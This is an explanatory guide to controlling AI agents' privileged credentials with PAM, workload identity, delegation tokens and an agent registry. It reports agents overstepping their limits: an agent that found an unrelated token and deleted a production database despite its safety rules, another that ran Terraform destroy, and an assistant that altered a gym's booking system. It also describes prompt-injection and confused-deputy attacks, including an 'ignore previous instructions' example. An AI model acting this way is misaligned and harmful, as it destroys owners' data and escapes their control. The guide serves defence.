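# Using privileged access management to control the credentials of AI agents

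## What privileged access management is and how AI agents differ from its usual users

Privileged access management (PAM) is the set of tools and procedures organisations use to hold, issue, limit and record privileged credentials. These are passwords, keys, tokens or roles that permit administrative or other high-impact actions, such as deleting a database or deciding who may log in to it. The target system is the database, server, cloud account or application that a credential gives access to. According to GCSB's *Privileged Access Management*, a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, organisations typically have more privileged accounts than employees, sometimes two or three times as many, and lose track of some of them. Many of these accounts belong to programs, such as the service accounts under which web servers and database servers run.

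Attackers look for privileged accounts because a single one can give access to almost everything. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector*, a reference design from NIST, the US standards institute, puts a security layer between users and these accounts.

Without that layer, an administrator knows the password and can use it at any time. This is standing privilege, which means that an identity (a person or program, as the target system recognises it) always has access, whether or not it has a task that needs it. PAM products keep passwords in a vault, a service that stores secrets or creates them on request, under access rules. A user who needs an account checks it out, which usually reserves it for that user alone, and checks it in when finished. The product then rotates the password by setting a new one, so any copy of the old one stops working. Some vaults can also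 create a dynamic credential for a single request and delete it when its time to live (TTL), the period for which it works, runs out.

Access can also take the form of a role. Microsoft lets an organisation make an administrator "eligible" for a role in its cloud directory. She can then activate the role for a set period by passing a second identity check and giving a written reason. Some roles also require approval. Until she activates the role, she has eligible privilege, which is access that an identity does not hold but would get on request. Just-in-time access begins when it is needed for a task and ends afterwards. Zero standing privilege is the aim that no identity keeps privileged access between tasks, which storing permanent passwords in a vault does not achieve.

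### One administrator, one session

Imagine a company with 40 production databases, the live ones on which its business runs. They contain indexes, lookup structures that let a database find a row without reading the whole table, and indexes need rebuilding from time to time. An administrator sees that one database has become slow and wants to rebuild an index. Her everyday account cannot do this. Her session would go roughly as Bravura Security's *Requesting / Checking Out Privileged Access*, the manual of one PAM product, lays it out, with a few details from elsewhere:

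1. She logs in to the PAM product with her password and a second factor, such as a security key or a prompt on her phone. DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), which sets the rules for privileged users at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, requires the second factor to be on a separate device.
2. She picks the administrator account of that one database, enters a reason and asks for an hour.
3. The product notifies an approver, who can approve, change or refuse the request. Bravura advises approving most requests automatically, because people who receive too many of them start to approve without reading.
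4. She checks out the account. The product either shows her the password or connects her itself. If it connects her, it acts as a broker, a service between the user and the target system that uses the credential so that the user never holds it.
5. She works while the product records. In Franklin County, Ohio's *Privileged Session Manager (PSM)*, a county government's instructions for such sessions, a message tells the user that recording has begun, and the county keeps the recording for 180 days.
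6. She logs off and checks the account in, and the product randomises the password. If she forgets, it forces the check-in when her time is up.

Products differ in some important details. Okta, a vendor of identity software, changes the password when a checkout ends but does not terminate the session, so an active user may stay signed in.

The procedure relies heavily on the judgment of the person at the keyboard. She knows she is there only to rebuild one index. If a row in the table read "now delete the backups", she would ignore it or report it to security.

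### An agent in the administrator's place

The company now assigns index maintenance in all 40 databases to an AI agent. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that runs a database query.

An AI agent can't complete a multi-factor login designed for people, because it has no phone on which to answer the prompt and can't physically touch a security key. The company could forward the codes to the agent, but then the same piece of software would hold both factors, and the second would prove very little. Software instead needs a workload identity, which it proves cryptographically while running, without a stored password.

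If the agent gets in, it can open 40 sessions at once, whereas the administrator worked on one database at a time. It can also get in quickly. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a security analyst's agent had a command line on a production server 37 seconds after the analyst opened a browser. An approver who already approves requests without much scrutiny will not read 40 of them more carefully, and a bad command can reach every database before anyone has watched the first recording. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), co-written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents can outpace human monitoring.

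Backup scripts also work fast, and PAM has handled their service accounts for years, but a script follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An agent can decide its own workflow as it goes, depending on what it finds. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main differences from traditional software. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. They add that the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs, and that agents may start sub-agents which their operators do not see. The index agent might find a disk too full for a rebuild and make room by dropping a table that looks unused. This could happen without an attack, and an approver who read "rebuild indexes" would have had no reason to refuse.

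An agent can also leak the password itself. An AI model works from its context, the running text of instructions, tool results and its own earlier output. If the PAM product displays a password to the agent, as it might to the administrator, the password becomes part of that text and can turn up later in a tool call, a summary or a log. Kim and colleagues list unintended tool outputs and logging among the ways agents leak sensitive data. Leaked copies work until the PAM product rotates the password at check-in, which may not happen for a good while if the job covers 40 databases.

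### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent might obey the row about the backups, which the administrator would have dismissed. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system, only a way to get text to the model. An attacker could reach the index agent through an address field in a customer form, if the agent samples rows to find out why a query is slow.

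Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such cure and may never have one. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by labelling untrusted text, training the model to give it less weight and scanning for known attacks. Filtering out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" offers limited protection because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

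David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a trusted program with more rights to do something the attacker cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

The six agencies describe how this might happen. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to make the agent modify contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alerts,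 and the logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed every action.

The attacker in this story did not need to steal a password, so the payments would have gone out even if the organisation had kept the agent's credentials in an excellent vault and rotated them hourly. Narrower permissions would have helped. If the agent had been able to draft payments but not approve them, the attacker could only have obtained drafts.

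In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider from outside the IT administrators' group tells a patching agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both, and its request to the target system doesn't name the insider. An on-behalf-of request, which names both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out, would let the target system check that the insider has no right to touch those logs. It would not stop an administrator who has that right, or an agent that someone has misled while it works for such an administrator. To stop those, the organisation needs a ceiling policy, a rule that limits what an agent may do for a person even if that person is allowed to do more.

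### Whether existing PAM is enough

Okta's article argues that governing agents does not require a new class of tool. Just-in-time access, session recording, least privilege and audit trails all still apply, but the identity model has to change so that the system treats the user as a pair, a human and an agent, and records both names. Since May 2026, DWP's standard has similarly required that any use of agentic AI tools be attributable to a named user and a unique agent ID.

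In Okta's demonstration, an analyst directed an agent to investigate a server for signs of an intrusion. The analyst logged in with a second factor, and the agent obtained a token that named them both. Okta's PAM product checked the token against its policy, issued a short-lived certificate and connected the agent through a gateway, so the agent never held a readable credential. In the test that followed, the model reliably refused to read the file containing the server's password hashes. After a few attempts, it complied with a request to analyse the memory map of a running process, which sounded like ordinary forensic work, but the server's command rules blocked the step.

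In this demonstration, a vendor tested its own product in its own lab, and the block worked because somebody had thought beforehand about what an investigator should be able to see. It is still the right kind of evidence, because the rule worked even after the model's judgement had failed. Okta sells both products involved, Okta Privileged Access and Okta for AI Agents, and the article also urges buyers to get their login system and PAM from the same platform. A customer that uses another company's PAM might have to replace it to keep its existing controls.

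By contrast, NHIMG's *Why do AI agents complicate traditional PAM models?* argues that traditional PAM suits agents poorly. NHIMG, the Non-Human Identity Management Group, offers a journal, research and guides on non-human identity, so it also benefits when agents are seen as a distinct problem. It argues that PAM was designed for a person who requests access, performs a bounded task and is reviewed afterwards, whereas an agent combines tools and changes tactics partway through. A credential checked out for good reason at the start of a task may no longer be appropriate ten minutes later, and a broad role such as "database administrator" permits nearly anything the agent might switch to. NHIMG cites a finding that 80% of organisations say their agents have already acted beyond their intended scope, which could mean anything from a harmless extra query to a breach. It recommends workload identity,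 short-lived credentials for single tasks, and a policy decision at the moment of each request.

Okta's demonstration had all of those. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the term PAM covers. Okta means the whole set of tools, while NHIMG mostly means the administrator's session described above and accepts that PAM can stay if organisations redesign it. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026), an October report on SailPoint, another identity vendor, has the same ambiguity. SailPoint's chief executive, Mark McClain, called traditional administrative methods insufficient, but the remedies in the report include just-in-time access and a human owner for every agent, which Okta would also support.

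NHIMG's argument is stronger where a company's PAM only shows passwords to whoever gets approval, and Okta's is stronger where the product can already broker connections and restrict individual commands. NHIMG also concedes a weakness that affects both positions, which is that an agent can combine individually permitted steps, within the lifetime of one token, into a result that nobody would have permitted.

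The company with 40 databases faces two different risks. A thief could copy the agent's credential and use it from somewhere else. Or an attacker could plant an instruction in a customer's address field, and the agent could read it and carry it out with its own valid access, without the credential ever leaving its place. What protection does PAM offer in each case?

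## Deciding which tasks may use privileged access and listing what agents already hold

No one can misuse access that an agent doesn't have, whether by stealing its credentials or by planting an instruction. So before the company chooses any tools, it has to decide whether an agent should maintain indexes with administrator rights at all, and find out what its agents can already access.

### What the agencies advise

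Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies leaves room for agents to do privileged work. It requires just-in-time credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions" and a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, rules that would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work. But the agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Read alone, that advice would rule out the index agent, because production databases are usually critical systems that hold sensitive data.

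The agencies don't reconcile the two passages. They may intend the strict sentence as a starting point and the other rules as conditions for going beyond it. They do advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widening access in phases, and they call for caution while standards and evaluation methods are still immature.

It may be more useful to judge a task's risk by everything its credential permits, because the agent may do something other than the job. Rebuilding an index is a modest job, but it becomes risky when the agent's password can also drop every table. If the credential permits only the rebuild, the action is still privileged, but the worst outcome is small. An agent could then follow both passages. An organisation that cannot issue such a narrow credential should follow the strict sentence and keep the agent out.

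The name of a task is a poor guide to its risk. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice, this time to individuals, after press reports about an AI assistant booking a gym class. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

### A rule for sorting tasks

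The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest of these to use, because nobody has good figures for how often an agent will do something unexpected, and the agencies themselves warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording. A workable rule can leave it out and ask, in this order:

1. **Would an ordinary script do?** If a programmer can write down the steps beforehand, the organisation should use a script with its own narrow account. An agent can help write it, and a person can read it before it runs. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist at all.
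2. **What is the worst thing the credential permits?** This means the credential and not the task, for the reason the gym showed.
3. **Can the organisation undo that, soon enough, with something the credential can't touch?** A backup that the same credential can delete doesn't count.

| Worst outcome the credential permits | Can the organisation undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Get access for each task automatically |
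| Minor | No | Act after a person approves |
| Serious | Yes, and it has tested the recovery | Act after a person approves |
| Serious | No | Propose the action, which a person then carries out |

Scripts can handle much index maintenance, and administrators have used them to schedule rebuilds for decades. The company's agent is useful in the remaining cases, when a database has slowed down and nobody yet knows which index, if any, is the cause. Most of that diagnosis requires only the right to read statistics. Rebuilding an index requires a privileged right, but a fairly harmless one, because the database can always recreate the index from the table. A badly timed rebuild may block a busy table for a while.

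Dropping a table belongs in the bottom row unless the company has a backup it has restored from. The administrator password allows both the rebuild and dropping a table, so the company has to judge its current arrangement by the more dangerous of the two, dropping a table. Under this rule, the agent should not have that password.

### Two deletions in 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. Its founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system used for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

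The agent looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but it could also delete volumes, which Crane says he didn't know. The agent deleted the volume with one call that took nine seconds, even though its instructions included safety rules against destructive commands. The volume turned out to hold production data. Its backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

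In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the deletion happened and adds that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment of a single project, and that the token in this incident covered the whole account because Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

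The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have saved the database. But a token for managing production domains presumably has to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the volume. The token involved should not have had the right to delete production volumes. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were.

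Two months earlier, an agent had deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is the platform owner's account of the incident. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it has built.

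1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and began building everything a second time.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system.
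4. The agent then proposed to run Terraform's "destroy" command, as a cleaner method than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it.

The command removed the database, the network and the servers, along with the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Both explanations are fair, but people will keep making setup mistakes. If the agent had lacked the right to delete the production database and its snapshots, this mistake would have led only to an evening of cleanup. The agent did need to delete something, so Grigorev would have had to limit its deletion rights to the new resources, most simply by keeping production in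 a separate cloud account. He has since turned on deletion protection, but notes that someone can still turn it off by command, so the agent's credential would also have to lack the right to do that.

Neither case involved an attacker. Narrower rights would have helped both PocketOS and Grigorev. A shorter-lived credential would probably have saved PocketOS, because a token that expired after the domain work would have been useless to the agent that found it. It would not have helped Grigorev, whose agent deleted the database during an authorised task while he watched.

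### Making the inventory

Crane could not have removed a right he didn't know about. Kurtz and Krawiecka assert in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems have access to. Roy Katmor, chief executive of the identity vendor Orchid, gives a reason in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026). Organisations approve the agent and the platform they built it on, but the usual reviews miss the accounts behind it. His example is an agent that sets up new employees and connects to the HR system, payroll, ticketing and several other applications. Each connection uses a token, a key, a service account or a borrowed human account. Katmor would list each agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its actual behaviour.

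For privileged credentials, the work can go as follows:

1. **Find the agents.** Asking each team is a start, but people forget the agents they tried out in spring. The company should also check its AI platforms, the coding tools on developers' laptops, scheduled jobs, and network logs for traffic to model providers. The agencies recommend a registry which the organisation regularly compares with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it.
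2. **Find every credential each agent can reach.** Somebody has to log in under the agent's own account, on the machine where it runs, and search whatever that account can read. This includes configuration files, command histories, vault entries and environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a running program. An agent that runs under a developer's account can reach everything the developer can. The inventory should record where each secret is, but never the secret itself.
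3. **Ask the target system what each credential permits.** The credential's name and the memory of whoever created it are not enough, as the domain token showed. The answer should include rights that the account inherits from groups.
4. **Name an owner.** This is a person who can explain what the credential is for and decide whether to revoke it.
5. **Write down the expiry date**, or "never".
6. **Look up the last use** in the target system's logs, for the credential as a whole and, if the logs allow, for its most destructive right.

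Listing the credentials that agents already hold usually takes the longest, because an agent may be able to reach far more credentials than anyone gave it. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in GitHub's automation service, where developers pass a secret to one step of a job. The service also wrote all the job's secrets to a temporary folder that the other steps could read. Developers had directly given secrets to about 4,500 outside plug-ins, but about 5,700 could read secrets through the folder.

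The third step can be just as surprising. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools.

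Once the company has the list, it can first remove each agent's access to credentials its tasks don't need. It can then turn to credentials that have no owner or that nobody has used for months. Disabling these for a while before deleting them is safer, because a job that runs only once a year may still need one, and some are embedded in program code where nobody remembers them.

For the index agent, the inventory has one entry: a permanent password that gives administrator rights on all 40 databases.

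### How many rights go unused

Most organisations that make such a list should expect to find far more rights than anyone uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's cloud analysis, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures predate the current generation of agents, and they measure different things.

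The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, published in March 2023. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations' accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These clouds offered over 40,000 permissions, and Microsoft classed more than half of them as high-risk, meaning that misuse could leak data or disrupt a service. Workload identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held.

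More than 60% of all identities had used none of their permissions in the past 90 days. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the 1% average, but if it is a plain mean over all identities, the active ones used an average of about 2.5% of their permissions or slightly more. Microsoft also sold a product for removing unused permissions, and organisations that ask for a risk assessment may not be typical.

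A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) covered 209 million identities in its customers' clouds in 2023. They had used 2% of their permissions, up from 1%, and the workload identities among them had used 3%. The share of workload identities that were inactive had fallen from 80% to 40%, which Microsoft credits partly to its product. The rise in permission use does not necessarily show progress, because the number of permissions had grown to 51,000 and the customers may have changed.

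The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a set of steps that GitHub runs automatically, such as testing new code. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the repository as well as read it. But GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the 99.8% mainly shows that hardly anyone changed the default. It doesn't measure how many workflows used that access. Some certainly did, because the researchers deliberately collected repositories in which workflows made changes or called GitHub's programming interface.

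Together, the studies give good evidence that people grant software whatever access is easiest to grant and seldom revoke it. This probably matters more with agents than with scripts, because an agent may find a use for a spare permission, and agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. The percentages are less useful to the company with 40 databases, because an account with hundreds of unused permissions to read settings could do little harm, while a single unused permission to drop tables could end the business.

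### Measuring standing privilege

A better measure would show how much access lies open, for how long and at what level. The company can calculate it from the inventory:

standing privilege = target systems × hours the access is usable

The result is in system-hours, or database-hours if the target systems are databases. The company should keep a separate total for each level of access, such as reading, changing and administering. It should count each system-hour once, at the highest level the agent has.

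The index agent performs six tasks a day, each lasting ten minutes. Its password works on all 40 databases around the clock, and a 30-day month has 720 hours:

40 databases × 720 hours = 28,800 database-hours a month

All 28,800 database-hours are at the administrator level. The tasks take up only 30 database-hours if each involves a single database. If the company gave the agent a permanent read-only account instead, the total would still be 28,800, but all of it would be at the reading level. A single combined figure would not show that improvement unless it gave administrator access more weight than reading access.

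Parkinson and colleagues suggest a related quantity, authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the course of a task. They weight the levels of access, offering 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering as a possible scale. This gives a single number they can use to charge agents for the access they hold. They concede that the absolute values are arbitrary, and nobody has shown that an hour of administrator access is as dangerous as nine hours of reading, so it is safer for an inventory to keep a separate total for each level.

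Counting database-hours has limits. A second copy of a password gives a thief another place to find it but doesn't change the total. A database of test orders also counts the same as one of medical records. The total shows how long something could go wrong, but not how much damage would follow. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a ten-minute window is long enough for a disaster if the credential permits one.

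Eligible privilege needs a figure of its own, in the same unit:

eligible privilege = target systems × hours in which a request for access would succeed

The index agent currently has no eligible privilege, because it never needs to request access. Suppose the company replaced the agent's permanent password with a PAM product that gave it administrator access to any database whenever it asked. Standing privilege would fall to the hours in which the agent was working, but eligible privilege would rise from zero to nearly 28,800 database-hours, still at the administrator level. A thief who copied an expired password could not use it to gain access. But if the agent read an instruction planted in a customer's address field, it could request the access it needed to carry the instruction out, and the product would grant it. To reduce eligible privilege, the company has to make the product refuse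 some requests, such as those for a database on which the agent has no open task.

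## Giving each agent its own identity

A PAM product can refuse the index agent access to a database on which it has no open task only if the product can identify the agent's requests. There is currently no way to do this, because the correct administrator password for any of the 40 databases could come from the agent, a script that somebody gave the same password, or a thief.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

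Teams in a hurry often give an agent an existing account, either a service account shared by several programs or the login of whoever set the agent up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments about agent identity, reports that it has quickly become common for people to share their personal and work credentials with agents.

If the index agent shared an account with the backup script and a reporting agent, the account would need all the rights that the three need. The reporting agent could then rebuild indexes, and the index agent could delete old backups. If a table disappeared, the logs would show only the account's name. The company also couldn't shut out the index agent without stopping the backups.

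An agent that borrows an administrator's login can do everything she can, and the target system records its actions as hers. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. If the administrator blames the agent for dropping a table, the system's records won't show whether she did it herself.

Giving each agent its own password or API key would end credential sharing, but NIST points out that a static key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

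### The first credential

The PAM product needs proof of an agent's identity before issuing it a credential. If that proof is another password, the company has to store the password where the agent can read it, and gains very little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this the bootstrap paradox, because the agent needs a credential to get a credential.

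Workload identity gets around this because the platform on which the agent runs can vouch for it. The platform started the program, so it can see what is running without asking for a secret. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the index agent, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator records in advance what counts as the index agent, such as a particular packaged copy of the program running under a particular account on the company's servers.
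2. The agent's program starts and asks an identity service on its machine for an identity document. It sends no password.
3. The service asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares that process with the administrator's record.
4. If they match, the service issues a signed document with the agent's name and an expiry time, typically an hour away or less.
5. The agent presents the document to the PAM product, which checks the signature and the expiry time. If the document is a certificate, the agent also has to prove that it holds the matching private key.
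6. The PAM product now knows which agent is asking. It decides separately whether to issue a credential for a database.

The service replaces the document before it expires, so nobody has to do it by hand. The machine needs an identity too, or an attacker could set up a false identity service on a laptop. A cloud provider can sign a statement about a server it started, and a security chip can do the same for the company's own hardware. The chain of trust therefore ends at the provider or the chip's manufacturer.

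This works best where the company controls the machines. SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. A supplier can't inspect the company's servers and has no particular reason to trust the identities they vouch for. An agent on a developer's laptop is also hard to identify separately, because it usually runs under the developer's own account, alongside her other programs. The index agent has neither problem as long as it runs on the company's servers and connects only to the company's databases.

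The document identifies the program, but it doesn't show what the model has read. An agent that has just read a planted instruction presents the same valid document as before. Many agents also call their model over a network, so the company could switch models without changing the program or its identity. South would therefore add the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity, so that access rules can take them into account.

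The first identity should carry no rights on any target system. Surapani and colleagues separate it from the authority to act so that it doesn't become a universal secret. The program has the identity document whenever it is running, and the document renews automatically. If all 40 databases accepted it for administrator access, the agent would have as much standing privilege as it does with its permanent password, although a stolen copy would stop working sooner.

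The document should therefore allow the agent only to ask the PAM product for access. A thief who copied it could also ask for access until the document expired, so the product still has to check each request against an open task.

### Acting alone or for a person

When monitoring shows at night that a database has slowed down, the index agent can start work without being asked. It then acts under its own authority, with a token that identifies only the agent. When an administrator asks the agent why a database is slow, it should make an on-behalf-of request, with a token that identifies both the administrator and the agent.

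To obtain the second token, the administrator first logs in with her second factor and receives a token in her name. The agent sends this token and its own identity document to an authorisation server, which returns the second token. In OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to another, the token's "sub" field can name the person and its "act" field the agent acting for her. The server signs the token, so the agent can't substitute a more powerful colleague's name.

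| | Borrowed login | Own authority | On-behalf-of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the token names | The person | The agent | The person and the agent |
| What limits access | The person's rights | The agent's rights | The person's rights and the agent's ceiling policy |
| Who is accountable | Unclear | The agent's owner | The person for delegating the task, the owner for the agent's setup |
| When it fits | Never | Automatic work that nobody in particular requested | Work that a person requested |

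Letting an agent act on its own authority is easier to set up, and a company may be tempted to do this for every task. An insider could then misuse the agent, as in the case of the patching agent and the firewall logs. The opposite mistake is to run overnight maintenance in an administrator's name. She would be accountable for work she didn't ask for, and the maintenance might stop when she left the company.

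An agent that sometimes acts on behalf of a user and sometimes acts alone needs limits for both. HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, the documentation for part of a commercial vault, specifies that ceiling policies limit an agent only in on-behalf-of requests. When the agent acts alone, only its ordinary rights limit it. A company that writes a careful ceiling policy but gives the agent broad rights of its own could therefore leave the agent most powerful when nobody is directing it.

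Agents that serve a group are harder to fit into either pattern. If an administrator and a trainee both give the index agent instructions in one chat channel, the agent could name the person whose message led to the request, but both people's messages are in its context, and the trainee's may have shaped what it does for the administrator. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. Until one does, a separate conversation for each person is safer.

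### Sub-agents

An agent may also pass part of its task to a sub-agent without passing on the limits that applied to it. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent forwards it to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the job was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment system accepts the request. The system can check who is calling, but it has no way to detect that the user only wanted a summary.

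To prevent this, rights should narrow at each delegation. A sub-agent should get only the target systems, actions and time that its own job requires, and never more than its parent has. Suppose the index agent may read statistics and rebuild an index in one database for ten minutes. After three minutes, it starts a sub-agent to find out which indexes no query uses. The sub-agent should be able to read statistics in that database for at most the remaining seven minutes, and should not be able to rebuild anything.

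South describes two ways to enforce this. In token exchange, the agent asks an authorisation server for a narrower token for the sub-agent. The server can apply the company's rules each time, but this adds some delay. Alternatively, token formats called macaroons and biscuits let whoever holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. This is quicker and suits networks with no central authority, but the company has trouble revoking tokens that have already been passed on. The index agent's company has a central authority and tasks that last ten minutes, so the delay would matter little.

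Whichever method it uses, the final request should include every name in the chain, from the administrator through the index agent to the sub-agent. Otherwise the database receives only the sub-agent's name.

Giving a sub-agent its own identity can take some engineering. Some sub-agents are separate programs, and the platform can issue each one its own identity document. Others are just a second conversation with the model inside the main agent's process, so the platform would give both agents the same document. To treat them differently, the company has to run the sub-agent as a separate process, or have the software around the model request a narrower token for the sub-agent and keep the broader one out of its reach.

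### Registering an agent

In the registry that the six agencies recommend, the index agent's entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unique name | index-agent |
| Owner | A named database administrator |
| Purpose | Find out why a production database has slowed down and rebuild indexes |
| Allowed roles | Read statistics and rebuild indexes in the 40 production databases |
| Sub-agents | May read statistics only |
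| End date | The next review, after which the PAM product refuses the agent unless its owner renews the entry |

An agent should keep the same name for as long as it exists, while its identity documents and credentials are replaced. Surapani and colleagues consider this combination the strongest pattern. Each run can also have its own number, so the company can tell simultaneous sessions apart.

The record of an agent's identity would also include its model, the authority of its system prompt (its standing instructions), its memory and the tools it may use, because changing any of these can change what the agent does. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its program. Adding a tool should therefore require a new approval.

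Products may not enforce all of this. HashiCorp's registry requires a unique name and ties each entry to exactly one identity in the vault, but the owner and purpose are optional, and there is no field for an end date. The company would have to require the owner and purpose through its own procedures and record the end date elsewhere.

In the same product, an identity can exist in the vault without a registry entry. The vault then treats it as an ordinary program, and the rules for agents don't apply. An unregistered agent that has been given such an identity could use any rights attached to it. For the same reason, deleting the index agent's entry on its end date would remove its ceiling policy but leave its identity and any attached rights in place, so the company also has to disable the identity. It should attach privileged roles to an identity only as part of registration, and regularly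 look for privileged identities that have no entry.

People may still run unregistered agents, using their own logins or a key from a configuration file. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and warn that burdensome procedures encourage them. If registering takes three weeks, many people will borrow a login instead, which takes a minute. Registration works better when it is quick and gives the agent working, narrowly limited access.

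### Keys that nobody can copy

An ordinary token is a bearer token, so the target system accepts it from anyone who presents it. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses this and four other incidents to argue that agents need something like passkeys.

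A passkey is a pair of keys for one website. The private key typically stays in the device's security hardware, and the browser determines which site it signs for, so a convincing fake site gets nothing useful. But the owner has to make a gesture, such as touching a sensor, each time. The proposal, from November 2026, replaces most of those gestures with a mandate that a person signs in advance:

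1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key for one agent and one service in the machine's security hardware. The model never holds it.
2. A person uses her own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the software that runs the agent supplies the service's address. The model can't choose it. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request.
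4. The service checks the signature and the mandate, along with a counter that has to rise with every request. If it doesn't rise, somebody may have cloned the key.
5. The service issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

A thief who copied that token could not use it on another computer. The mandate also links the key to a named person, and the service receives a rating from 0 to 3 for how well the machine protects the key. A company could require level 2, which means dedicated security hardware, for all privileged access.

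The design offers less protection when an agent follows a planted instruction. Such an agent can't log in to the attacker's server, but it can still misuse any service its mandate covers. Malicious software on the same machine could also request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator rejects requests from programs it didn't start, but this check is software, so an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it.

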